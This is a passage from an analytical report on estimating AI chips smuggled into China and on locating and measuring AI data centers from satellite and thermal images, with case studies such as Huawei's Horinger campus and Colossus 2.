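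Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for servers and 75 for individual cards. Sellers who stated their stock had an average of about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. If the other listings had similar stock, the total would be about 98,000 chips. However, only some sellers on one of the sites gave these figures, and some listings may be fake, so while the listings are good evidence that a market exists, they are a poor basis for estimating its size.

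For 2025, Epoch AI widened its range for the number of vendors to between 20 and 200 because journalists had published fewer counts. It also allowed for much larger sellers between April and July, when Washington had restricted the H20 and Chinese buyers had more reason to look for smuggled chips. One seller, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold almost $400 million of chips in that period. Epoch AI converts the Financial Times' $1 billion into about 24,000 chips, so $400 million would be about 9,600 chips, or 38,000 at an annual rate. That is close to the 40,000 Epoch AI used as its near-maximum. Epoch AI also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through vendors that reporters could find, and scaled up the total accordingly.

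The uncertainty in total sales depends on how strongly vendors' sales are correlated. If a single random draw sets the average for all 75 vendors, they could sell anywhere from 15,000 to 900,000 chips in total. If each vendor's sales vary independently, most of the variation cancels, and the total stays within about 25% of 200,000. That total reflects a few very large vendors, which raise the average well above 1,560 chips. Epoch AI compromised by modeling a market-wide shock shared by all vendors, plus individual variation. Its resale estimate is 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

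### Averaging the two routes

Epoch AI combined the routes by taking a weighted average of their simulated results, with more weight on diversion because some of those cases come with specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000, even though the midpoint of the two routes' medians is 615,000 and the extra weight on diversion should pull the estimate below that.

Averaging the two routes raises the median because both distributions have long upper tails. Suppose that each route is equally likely to give 250,000, 500,000 or 1 million. Averaging one draw from each gives nine equally likely results: 250,000, 375,000 twice, 500,000, 625,000 twice, 750,000 twice, and 1 million. The median is 625,000, compared with 500,000 for each route, because a high draw raises the average more than a low draw reduces it. The combined interval is also narrower than either of the originals because extreme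 results become rarer. The average reaches 1 million only when both routes do, which happens one time in nine instead of one in three.

The narrowing is justified only if the errors in the two routes are independent. Epoch AI does not state its weights, but treating the routes as independent lognormal distributions weighted 60 to 40 gives a median of 660,000 and an interval from about 290,000 to 1.5 million, almost the same as the published result. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the same weights would give a median of 600,000 and an interval from 200,000 to 1.9 million. Some errors probably are correlated, because five of the twelve diversion cases also appear in the resale evidence and both routes rely on some of the same journalists. The published interval is therefore probably somewhat too narrow.

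This also weakens Epoch AI's statement that the true total almost certainly exceeds 300,000 H100e, because the diversion route alone leaves roughly a one in five chance that the total is lower.

### Why three similar estimates are not three confirmations

ChinaTalk's estimate of smuggled chips covers the same period and is also in H100e. In a published comparison, Epoch AI converted the CNAS figure for 2024 into H100e.

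| Estimate | 2024 (H100e) | 2025 (H100e) | Total (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | | |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 (17,500–780,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (193,500–1.345 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.289 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.593 million) |

All the intervals overlap, but the agreement is weak evidence because the estimates share many inputs. ChinaTalk adopted the CNAS median of 140,000 chips for 2024, then ran a similar simulation for 2025. Epoch AI reused the CNAS vendor counts for 2024 and the CNAS sales range for both years. If CNAS overestimated how much a typical vendor sells, ChinaTalk's 2024 figure and Epoch AI's resale figure are both too high.

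The estimates also share the Super Micro indictment as an input. It accounts for half the compute in Epoch AI's case list, and ChinaTalk raised its 2025 median from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the news. Only Epoch AI's diversion estimate is largely independent of the CNAS model, and it depends heavily on the detection rate. The gap between Malaysian and Chinese trade records comes from separate data, but it covers only one smuggling route and has possible innocent explanations.

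The estimates differ partly because they assume different mixes of chips. ChinaTalk counted every chip smuggled in 2024 as an H100. Grunewald and Fist's mix included many older A100s, so their 140,000 chips convert to only about 103,000 H100e. With that correction, ChinaTalk's total would be 415,000. For 2025, Epoch AI estimated 30% more chips than ChinaTalk but 54% more compute, because it assumed that about half were Blackwells.

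Estimates from such models can change greatly over time. In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist estimated a 50% chance that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024 if they made a concerted effort. Twenty months later, their median estimate for that year was eleven times as high.

Grunewald and Fist's 2025 model may also have underestimated the likelihood of the largest schemes. In its second pathway, cloud companies act as fronts, each buying between 10,000 and 100,000 chips a year and sending at least 40% of them to China. Grunewald and Fist gave this pathway only a 20% chance of operating alongside the small vendors in 2024. The alleged schemes involving Super Micro's customer and Megaspeed closely resemble this pathway.

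### What courts have established

Epoch AI's estimate of 282,000 smuggled H100 equivalents includes chips from admitted smuggling, unproven charges and press reports. Epoch AI cites a plea deal for only one case, Hao Global, which involved 1,776 H100s, or 0.6% of the total.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the indictment unsealed in March 2026 in the much larger Super Micro case. Prosecutors allege that a Southeast Asian firm, identified only as Company-1, bought $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 while posing as their final user. They quantify the diversion only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million of servers allegedly went to China. At the average price in Epoch AI's list, that is about 16,000 chips, a fifth of the 80,000 it counts. Prosecutors also allege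 that "most" of the servers went to China, which is why Epoch AI set its minimum at half.

The alleged concealment shows how paper records and inspections can mislead analysts. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) reports that the manufacturer's compliance team held up shipments and began audits. The defendants allegedly responded by using a "friendly" auditor, false data center leases and non-working replica servers. An inspector who counted those replicas would have placed the chips in Southeast Asia when they were already in China.

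One defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, adds that Super Micro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw has pleaded not guilty and that a third defendant had not appeared in court. Super Micro itself is not a defendant. Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it doesn't establish that 80,000 chips reached China.

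Epoch AI had treated Super Micro and Megaspeed as separate cases, but it may have counted some chips twice. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) describes a new indictment in December alleging that the group diverted servers partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. If all of Megaspeed's missing chips were also in the Super Micro figure, the list would shrink from 282,000 to 171,000 H100e, and the discounted total at 25% detection would fall from 610,000 to about 430,000. Complete overlap is unlikely, because Epoch AI cites reports that Megaspeed had other suppliers.

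The Singapore case has also grown. Grunewald and Fist put its value at $390 million, which matches the sum of two entries in Epoch AI's list. *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) reported charges against four firms in July, and *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* (Tan, 2026) reported in November that a fifth person faced charges. *Nvidia chips fraud* (AsiaOne, 2026) links the latest charges to 917 servers, or about 7,300 chips at eight per server. Epoch AI's count may already include some or all of these chips. The charges are mainly for fraud in buying the servers, and early investigations traced the shipments only as far as Malaysia, so convictions would not prove that the chips reached China.

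Court cases can occasionally help locate smuggled chips. US prosecutors say the Super Micro defendants exchanged encrypted messages with Company-1's executives and brokers about where in China to send the servers, so American officials may know some of the destinations. They would have no such messages for schemes they haven't found. If the 25% detection rate is right, those schemes account for three quarters of the smuggled compute, or about 500,000 H100e using Epoch AI's median estimate. Anyone enforcing an emergency halt would have to find these chips some other way.

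## Measuring a data center from satellite images

Analysts can use satellite images of a known data center to estimate how much power its computers draw and roughly how many AI chips it holds. Unlike methods based on sales figures or customs records, this one starts from a specific site, which analysts must first locate. Epoch AI's *Methodology* documents a detailed public version of the approach, which the group uses for its database of AI data centers. The approach suits large sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts.

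### Features visible from above

Almost all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, which has to leave the building. At most modern AI data centers, the cooling equipment is outside, on the roof or along the walls. Epoch AI looks for this equipment along with rows of backup generators and a substation, which connects the site to the grid. A building of similar size with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse, according to *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a Federation of American Scientists guide by a trained imagery analyst.

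How much an analyst can see depends on the resolution, which is the length of ground that one pixel covers.

| Feature | Appearance from above | Resolution needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared land, new buildings | Bare ground, then large pale roofs | 10 meters |
| Substation | Gray lot with transformers and steel frames | 50 centimeters |
| Backup generators | Rows of plain rectangular containers without fans | 50 centimeters |
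| Cooling towers | Blocks with a few large round fans | 50 centimeters |
| Air-cooled chillers | Boxes with a grid of small fans | 30 centimeters or finer |

In a satellite image with 50-centimeter pixels, a cooling tower fan 5.5 meters wide is 11 pixels across, while a chiller fan, which is only about a meter wide, is about two. Both are smaller than one pixel in the free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, which have 10-meter pixels. Sharper images cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each. Epoch AI uses the free images to date construction and the sharper ones to count cooling units.

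The other two features, substations and backup generators, are less useful for measuring power. In China, operators often put the substation inside a building, so only the cables coming out are visible. American air quality permits often list the number and size of a site's backup generators, but backup capacity can be far below the site's peak demand, and increasingly is at the largest AI sites. Copies of permits are also much harder to get outside the United States.

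### From cooling units to H100-equivalents

Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that a unit's capacity depends closely on features visible from above, such as the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space the unit takes up. An analyst who has identified and counted the units can then work through four formulas:

- IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
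- Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE
- Chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)
- H100e = chips × H100e per chip

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling units must also remove. Peak PUE is PUE calculated from maximum rather than average power. When it lacks better evidence, Epoch AI sets peak PUE at 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. The server overhead covers the processors, memory and networking that share a server with the AI chips, and the IT overhead covers computing equipment outside those servers. These two overheads together multiply the chip's own power by about 1.74.

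Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, allows a check of the first formula. One building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters wide. From these measurements the model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, or 30 megawatts per tower. A permit for the same building gives a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons per minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton", which is 4,396 watts of heat:

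144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts = 211.7 megawatts

The model's estimate of cooling capacity differs from the permit's figure by 0.6%. This is good evidence that the model can size a cooling tower correctly, but it doesn't test the later steps. A PUE between 1 and Google's assumed peak of 1.2 would put the building's IT power between 175 and 210 megawatts. Operators also install spare units. If one of the seven towers were a spare, the building would need only six-sevenths of the estimated cooling capacity.

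Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin illustrates the later steps. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) gives an IT power of 369 megawatts and assumes that the chips are Nvidia B200s. Each B200 can draw 1,200 watts in Nvidia's large racks and equals about 2.53 H100e:

- 369 million watts ÷ (1,200 × 1.74) ≈ 177,000 chips
- 177,000 × 2.53 ≈ 447,000 H100e

The database entry gives 446,000, so Epoch AI evidently used much the same inputs.

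### How wrong the cooling model can be

Epoch AI calculates that 80% of its IT power estimates will be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 megawatts, the 80% interval is therefore 71 to 140 megawatts. If the errors are lognormal, the 90% interval would be about 65 to 154 megawatts.

This error rate comes from sites where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips. The model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of those figures. Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on the same data after its initial predictions were further off, so errors at new sites may be larger. Product specifications suggest that a unit's real capacity could be half or twice the prediction, depending on how the operator runs it, though Epoch AI has not seen errors that large.

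The figure of 1.4 also applies only if the analyst has identified the equipment correctly. At Fairwater, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, four times its current estimate for the site. Both look like rows of very large fans from above. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center* reports that Fairwater pumps hot water through cooling fins on each side of the building, and 172 fans, each 20 feet (6.1 meters) wide, blow air over the fins. The water stays in a closed loop, whereas an evaporative tower lets some of its water turn to vapor, which removes much more heat per fan. Omaha's towers have a capacity of 15 megawatts per fan, while 369 megawatts spread over Fairwater's 172 fans is only about 2 megawatts each.

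Epoch AI noticed the error because 1.5 gigawatts was unrealistic for a building of that size. An error that only doubled the estimate might have looked plausible. The best protection against such errors is a second source that doesn't depend on the cooling units. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of total power per building, some from reported power capacity and others from the cooling and chip models. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. Analysts will seldom have that many sources for a Chinese site.

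Some buildings don't fit the model. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less viable as chips get hotter. But ServerNews' *Huawei представила четырёхуровневый 3D-ЦОД в качестве эталона для ИИ-кластеров* (2026) describes a new Huawei design in the city of Wuhu that stacks cooling, computing, power and backup supply on four levels. If the lower levels hold equipment that would otherwise stand outside, analysts will see less of it in satellite images.

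### Huawei's data center at Horinger

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest known AI data centers in China, and its measurement is the best-documented use of the method on a Chinese site. The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) left the North zone out of their estimate because its roofs have far fewer cooling towers than those in the other zones. AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average, so a lightly cooled building is unlikely to be full of them. The North zone could still hold a modest number of AI chips, which the estimate would miss.

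The construction history comes mainly from images, as set out in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026).

| Date | What the images showed | Estimated IT power | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Land clearing in all three zones | 0 | 0 |
| February 2025 | Building 1 structurally complete, Building 4 still missing several cooling towers | 0 | 0 |
| June 2025 | Fans turning at Building 1 | 42 megawatts | 19,000 |
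| March 2026 | Vapor above Building 1, but none above Building 4, where a crane was still at work | 42 megawatts | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | Fans turning and cars parked at Building 4 | 87 megawatts | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | Fans turning at Building 5 | 170 megawatts | 81,000 |

A still photograph can reveal a turning fan because many satellites record each color at a slightly different moment. The blades move between exposures and leave colored "ghosts" in the combined image. Vapor above an evaporative tower is a sign that the tower is removing heat. Both are good evidence that a building is running, but their absence is weaker evidence that it is idle, because vapor is harder to see in warm or dry air and operators can switch off fans in winter. Each start date is also only the latest possible one. Building 4 could have begun full operation at any time between the March and May images.

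Neither sign shows how many servers are switched on, so the estimate relies on other sources for that. The cooling model gives 286 megawatts of IT power for four buildings, one of which has shown no sign of operating. Epoch AI multiplied each building's capacity by about 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger New Area, the development zone that contains the campus. The result for all four buildings is 217 megawatts, close to the 216 megawatts Epoch AI projects once the last one opens. The three buildings already operating account for 170 megawatts.

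| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling capacity | Enough for 286 megawatts of IT power in four buildings | Images and the cooling model |
| Buildings operating | Three of the four | Images |
| Racks in use | About 76% | A reported figure for the whole development zone |
| Chip model | Almost all Ascend 910C | Estimates of Huawei's sales, with an assumed four-month delay |
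| Speed of a 910C | About 0.76 H100e | Huawei's disclosures |

The 170 megawatts correspond to 104,700 Ascend 910Cs and 7,700 older 910Bs, at about 1.5 kilowatts per chip including overheads. Together, the chips provide the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, of which the 910Cs account for nearly 80,000.

The occupancy rate is the weakest of these inputs. It covers an entire zone, including data centers unrelated to Huawei or AI, and Epoch AI applies it to a new building from the day its fans start running. A flagship site that Huawei fills with its own chips could easily be fuller than its neighbors. The operating buildings would hold 107,000 H100e if every rack were in use and 53,000 at 50% occupancy. Chinese occupancy rates are also contested. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, call the idea that China's data centers are empty one of the market's "lazy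 assumptions", and note that published estimates of the country's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15.

Cottier and Bye give a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, which is much wider than the cooling model's error alone would produce. The extra width is appropriate because the other inputs are also uncertain. As a check, they point out that Horinger would have used only 11% of the 910Cs that Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026. The estimate is therefore possible, but one twice as high would pass the same test. The site also can't be used to confirm the sales estimates, because Epoch AI relied on them to decide which chips to assume it uses.

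Estimates of future capacity rely even more on documents. According to a local government announcement, Building 2 completed an acceptance filing around September 23, 2026. Epoch AI allows three more months for installing servers and expects the building to bring the site to 104,000 H100e in late December. For Building 6, it takes a reported capacity of 100,000 accelerator cards and again multiplies by the occupancy rate.

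### The comparison with Colossus 2

Cottier and Bye's main finding is that Horinger has about 7% of the AI compute of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts that site at 1,112,000 H100e and 946 megawatts of IT power. Colossus 2 has 14 times as much compute as Horinger because it has 5.6 times as much power and its Nvidia chips provide about 2.5 times as much computing capacity per megawatt as Horinger's Huawei chips.

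SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing describes two clusters of 110,000 chips each and a further expansion of at least 220,000. At about 2.53 H100e each, those 440,000 chips make 1,112,000 H100e. Satellite images served mainly to establish when each phase was running, but they also provided a check on the filing. In September 2025, Epoch AI counted 121 air-cooled chillers, enough for about 200 megawatts, while the filing gave 210 megawatts for the first cluster. By June 2026, the visible cooling could support about 850 megawatts of IT power, 10% less than the estimate based on the filing.

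Nearly all the uncertainty in the 7% therefore comes from the estimate for Horinger. At the ends of Cottier and Bye's interval, Horinger would have between 3% and 13% of Colossus 2's compute. Even at 13%, the conclusion that China's known flagship sites are far smaller holds. This doesn't mean China's national total is proportionally as small, since a country can spread its chips over many sites.

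### When images and announcements disagree

Companies have commercial reasons to exaggerate their progress, and satellite images can reveal when they do. The Federation of American Scientists followed a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where the developer Khazna announced 20 halls of 5 megawatts each in October 2024. Khazna said it had broken ground, and a free Sentinel-2 image from the day before the announcement supported this, showing disturbed earth and the outline of the site. On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the "steel structures" were complete, but an image from April 3 showed that workers had not finished the foundations. The visible metal frames were only nearing completion in late August.

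The Federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the change in Khazna's schedule is harder to explain away. In October 2024 Khazna said the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, and six months later it gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase. An analyst who added 100 megawatts to the UAE's total on the original date would have been more than a year early.

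The Federation's other case was xAI's first Colossus data center, also in Memphis. xAI had a permit for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from an airplane in April 2025 showed 35. After residents complained, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. The airplane photographs were the key evidence of the extra turbines, although the Federation argues that satellite images could have shown them too.

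The Federation's analyst also estimated power at Colossus from the size of a substation. The local utility had published an annotated image giving a capacity of 150 megawatts for one substation, and the analyst inferred that another of about the same size would also supply 150. The utility later announced an additional 150 megawatts, which fitted that inference, while the substation used for comparison was supplying 142. The method worked well here only because the utility had published the capacity of a very similar substation next door. By comparison, the Federation reports that estimates from Colossus's cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, against a published capacity of 300.

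Announcements can easily overstate a site's capacity, as happened with Galaxy, a Chinese campus in the Inner Mongolian city of Ulanqab. In August 2026, Global Times' *World's largest single AI computing facility enters operation in China's Ulanqab* (2026) reported that the builder, Envision, had completed the campus and that it supported 1 million GPUs. w.media's *Envision commissions 2 GW AI infrastructure campus in Inner Mongolia* included the press release's qualification that this was the number "when fully built". The same release gave a computing power of 1 million petaflop/s (1,000 exaflop/s), almost half of the official national total for June 2026.

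Visitors in September found a much smaller site, with a finished first phase of 120 megawatts and the rest of the campus still under active construction (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia*, 2026). Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) lists Galaxy as operational from November 1, with 118 megawatts of IT power and 48,000 H100e. At the 1.5 kilowatts per chip implied by the Horinger estimate, 118 megawatts could run fewer than 80,000 chips. The visitors also found that Galaxy's cooling design has no central chillers, which makes the site harder to measure from above.

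### Thermal images

Ordinary satellite images record reflected sunlight, so they show heat only indirectly, through spinning fans or vapor. A thermal sensor records infrared radiation from warm surfaces and could in principle show whether a data center is running even when no spinning fans or vapor are visible. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to determine when a data center started operating and to identify its cooling equipment. The Federation of American Scientists considers thermal satellite images promising but left testing them to future research.

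The boldest claims come from companies that sell the images. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) claims that its 3.5-meter-resolution satellite images can reveal when a data center starts operating, days or weeks before a public announcement. Its example is a Bitcoin mine in Texas, where it claims to distinguish the substation units and other equipment under load. SatVu doesn't compare its readings with metered electricity use. It also promises oversight "regardless of weather", but clouds block thermal infrared as well as visible light.

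At this resolution, a cooling tower fan 5.5 meters wide would cover about two pixels, so a row of active towers could stand out from a row of idle ones. Converting the brightness of those pixels into megawatts is much harder. An evaporative tower carries away most of its heat as water vapor and stays fairly cool, while an air-cooled chiller removing the same amount of heat blows out hot air. An analyst would need to know the type of cooling and the local weather, and would ideally calibrate the readings at a similar site with a known load.

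SynMax (2026), another company that sells this kind of monitoring, flew a thermal drone over Fairwater in August 2026 because an industry database still listed two halls as under construction. SynMax calls the drone images "ground truth" for one of the halls. But Microsoft had already announced in June that its first facility there was fully operational, so the flight is stronger evidence that the database was out of date than that thermal images can reveal when a data center has secretly started operating. Foreign analysts also can't count on permission to fly drones over Chinese data centers, so they have to rely on coarser satellite images.

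Thermal images would be most useful for checking whether a known site has stopped after an emergency halt order. A large drop in heat would be strong evidence that the site had cut most of its power use. But a site still running a tenth of its chips, about 8,000 H100e at Horinger, might be hard to distinguish from one running only pumps and ordinary servers.

### Chip model, owner and workload

In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking AI compute because they show little about a site's power use or the type and number of its chips. The cooling model partly addresses the power problem, but the chip problem remains. If Horinger's 170 megawatts powered Nvidia B200s instead of Ascends, the same formulas would give about 206,000 H100e, well above the top of Cottier and Bye's interval.

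On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI revised its view of the chips at Wuhu, another Huawei campus. It cut its compute estimate from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e but its power estimate by only 1%, from 199 to 197 megawatts. The new entry lists about 173,000 chips, nearly half of them Nvidia H20s. Because the power estimate barely changed, the satellite images can't have driven such a large cut in compute. Six days later, Cottier and Bye still named Wuhu as one of two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, which remains true of its power but not its compute.

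The conversion from power to compute can vary even between sites that use the same chip. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that 221 megawatts at another site in Inner Mongolia supports 123,000 H100e of Ascend 910Cs, which implies about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. At the rate for Horinger, the same power would support only about 109,000 H100e. The evidence that the site is operating is also weaker than at Horinger for several buildings. Epoch AI inferred that these were running because three months had passed since workers finished the structure.

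Images taken during construction can sometimes help, because an open foundation may show where the builders intend to put rows of racks. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that analysts could use this layout to estimate how many racks the finished building holds. The estimate would improve a chip count but wouldn't identify the chips, and it requires a sharp image from the few weeks when the foundation is exposed.

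Ownership is usually just as hard to see. VNET, which built the Bayin Ulanqab campus, rents out data centers. Until October 30, Epoch AI listed VNET as the owner of the chips. It now lists ByteDance as both owner and user but marks both as speculative. At Colossus 2, Epoch AI lists Anthropic as one of three users, which no image of the site could show. Images also don't show the type of work, since a cluster used to train a new model looks the same from above as one used to answer customers' questions.

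A government enforcing an emergency halt might not need to identify a data center's owner before acting. The address is enough to send inspectors, and a utility can cut the power at the substation. The backup generators would then start automatically, so someone on site would have to shut them down.

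## Searching for data centers nobody has announced

An analyst can measure a data center from above only after finding it, and no public list of data centers is complete. Researchers usually start with news reports and official documents, then use satellite images to confirm what they have read. This approach favors large sites and countries that publish their permits, so public databases cover China poorly.

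### Where the leads come from

Epoch AI finds sites through company announcements, news reports, social media posts and databases. While looking for a Meta data center in an Ohio business park, its researchers happened to notice Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby.

News reports often give only a rough location. After reading in The New York Times about Amazon data centers in Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers looked through satellite images of Madison County and found a large area of freshly cleared land. Closer images showed buildings that matched an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. The search worked because they knew which county to look in and what Amazon's buildings look like, and someone looking for a secret site would probably know neither.

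If images alone don't reveal a site, a permit may give its address. Applications for American air quality permits often also include blueprints and the number of planned buildings. Epoch AI points out, though, that US local governments differ in what they publish. For sites in China, analysts often have no permits to consult. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists regulatory filings among its evidence, while the entries for Horinger and Bayin Ulanqab list none.

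Chinese tenders and investment filings fill part of this gap. Bloomberg used them to identify 39 planned AI data centers in western China with about 115,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. One state-owned site in Yiwu County, Xinjiang, would hold about 80,500 of them. That is as much compute as Huawei has at Horinger, so satellite images should show whether anyone built it. The other 38 sites would average about 900 chips each, too few to stand out in satellite images, so the documents may be the only public trace of them. But US rules barred these companies from buying the chips, so the plans are weak evidence that any arrived.

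Older commercial databases are much longer but less specific to AI. According to Bordelon, a librarian at Princeton, one from 451 Research covers more than 13,000 data centers in 130 countries, including ordinary corporate and cryptocurrency sites. The Federation of American Scientists warns that such listings vary in completeness and accuracy. They may be most useful for ruling sites out, since an analyst who spots an unfamiliar building can check whether it is already listed.

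Researchers can also scan a district without any lead. In a webinar, CPR (2026) demonstrated a script that downloads two free satellite images of the same area, taken a year apart on days with little cloud, so that new construction stands out. Each image covers a square 6 kilometers wide at 10 meters per pixel. Covering China's 9.6 million square kilometers would take about 267,000 squares, although most contain little but desert, mountains or farmland. The comparison only finds new construction, so it would miss chips in an existing building. The Federation of American Scientists notes that small and medium-sized data centers might be in such buildings.

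### How much the databases cover

Epoch AI launched its current database in November 2025 with 13 American sites (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*). The database's coverage is the AI compute at the listed sites divided by an estimate of the world total.

| Date | Sites | Estimated share of world AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 13 | 15% |
| September 2026 | 86 | 44% |
| December 2026 | 99 | 46% |

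The 90% interval for the latest figure is 30% to 79%, so between 21% and 70% of the world's AI compute is at sites outside the database.

Each new site now adds much less coverage. The first 13 sites contributed about 1.2 percentage points each, the next 73 about 0.4, and the most recent 13 about 0.15. The decline comes partly from growth in the world total, which lowers the share held by sites already on the list, and probably also from Epoch AI's decision to look for the biggest sites first. Epoch AI reports that the 99 sites have a combined power capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, or about 206 megawatts each on average. It acknowledges that many sites below 100 megawatts are missing and that together they could hold a lot of compute. It also leaves out most data centers that opened before 2024, some of which still run older AI chips.

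The worldwide figure is a poor guide to coverage of China. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which reuses Epoch AI's data, found that only three of the 86 sites were Chinese, and attributed this to the limits of open sources. By November, Epoch AI had added at least one more Chinese site, the Galaxy campus. The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects* counts 62 computing centers in Horinger New Area alone. Many of those may be small or hold few AI chips, but nobody outside China has published a check of all 62.

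An earlier Epoch AI dataset covered more places in less depth. To compile it, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, 2025) ran automated Google searches for every 12-day window from January 2019 to March 2025. They collected more than 20,000 web pages and used a language model to extract the names and chip counts of large AI systems. This produced about 2,500 candidates, which they checked by hand. They also used the TOP500 and other lists, and two Chinese-language analysts searched for systems in China.

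The dataset covered an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. It put the United States at about 75% of the listed performance and China at 15%. China's share of the list equals its share of the world only if the researchers found the same fraction of capacity everywhere. If they found 20% of China's and 10% of everyone else's, China's real share would be:

(15 ÷ 0.20) ÷ (15 ÷ 0.20 + 85 ÷ 0.10) = 8%

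If the two coverage rates were reversed, the share would be 26%. Epoch AI's later estimate of 10%, based on trade and production data, is within this range, but the range also includes shares more than twice as high.

Pilz and colleagues tested their coverage of China by comparing the systems they found with IDC's estimate of the national total. Those systems made up between 10% and 14% of the total from 2020 to 2023, and 20% in 2024. Coverage looks much lower when measured by individual chips. The dataset included only about 2,000 of at least 200,000 A800s and H800s, 8,000 of the 310,000 Hopper chips that ByteDance reportedly owned, and none of Tencent's 230,000. Some of the difference arises because many Chinese entries give a system's speed but not its chips. Those speeds are less reliable because Chinese announcements often omit the numerical precision or combine several campuses, so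 the 20% could be too high.

The researchers withheld their method for finding Chinese systems because some pages on Chinese websites cited in earlier reports were later redacted or replaced with malware. Withholding the method protects their sources but prevents other analysts from checking what the search was likely to miss.

### How size affects detection

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small an AI data center can be and still be recognizable to outsiders. It considers three sizes and assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site.

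| Size | Power | Cooling equipment | Ordinary buildings with similar equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 megawatts | Large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers | Few of the same size |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 megawatts | Packaged air conditioners | 43% of US commercial buildings |

The largest of these sites needs only about 2,000 square meters of floor space, so its cooling equipment looks far too big for the building. The smallest fits in a 12-meter shipping container.

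Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the largest site is distinctive by citing a US survey in which only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters had a cooling tower. But they call chillers unremarkable at the middle size, even though only 3% of commercial buildings have those too. The presence of a cooling tower therefore can't be what makes the largest site stand out. Their better argument is that a 10-megawatt site needs tall rows of towers on the ground, while an ordinary building might have one small unit on its roof.

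Satellite images reveal power and cooling, so the amount of compute that can escape notice depends on how efficient the chips are. Based on Epoch AI's efficiency estimates, ten megawatts could run about 12,000 H100e of Nvidia B200s at Microsoft's Fairwater site, but only about 4,800 H100e of Huawei chips at Horinger. As chips become more efficient, more compute will fit into sites too small to recognize.

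Some proposed agreements would cover clusters much smaller than satellites can find. Koopmanschap and Barten list one that would monitor any group of more than 16 H100s, and another that would require a license above 10¹⁷ operations per second, or about 100 H100s at 16-bit precision.

### Clymer's image classifier

The 10-megawatt threshold comes mainly from one test. In 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built a classifier to distinguish data centers from other buildings in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

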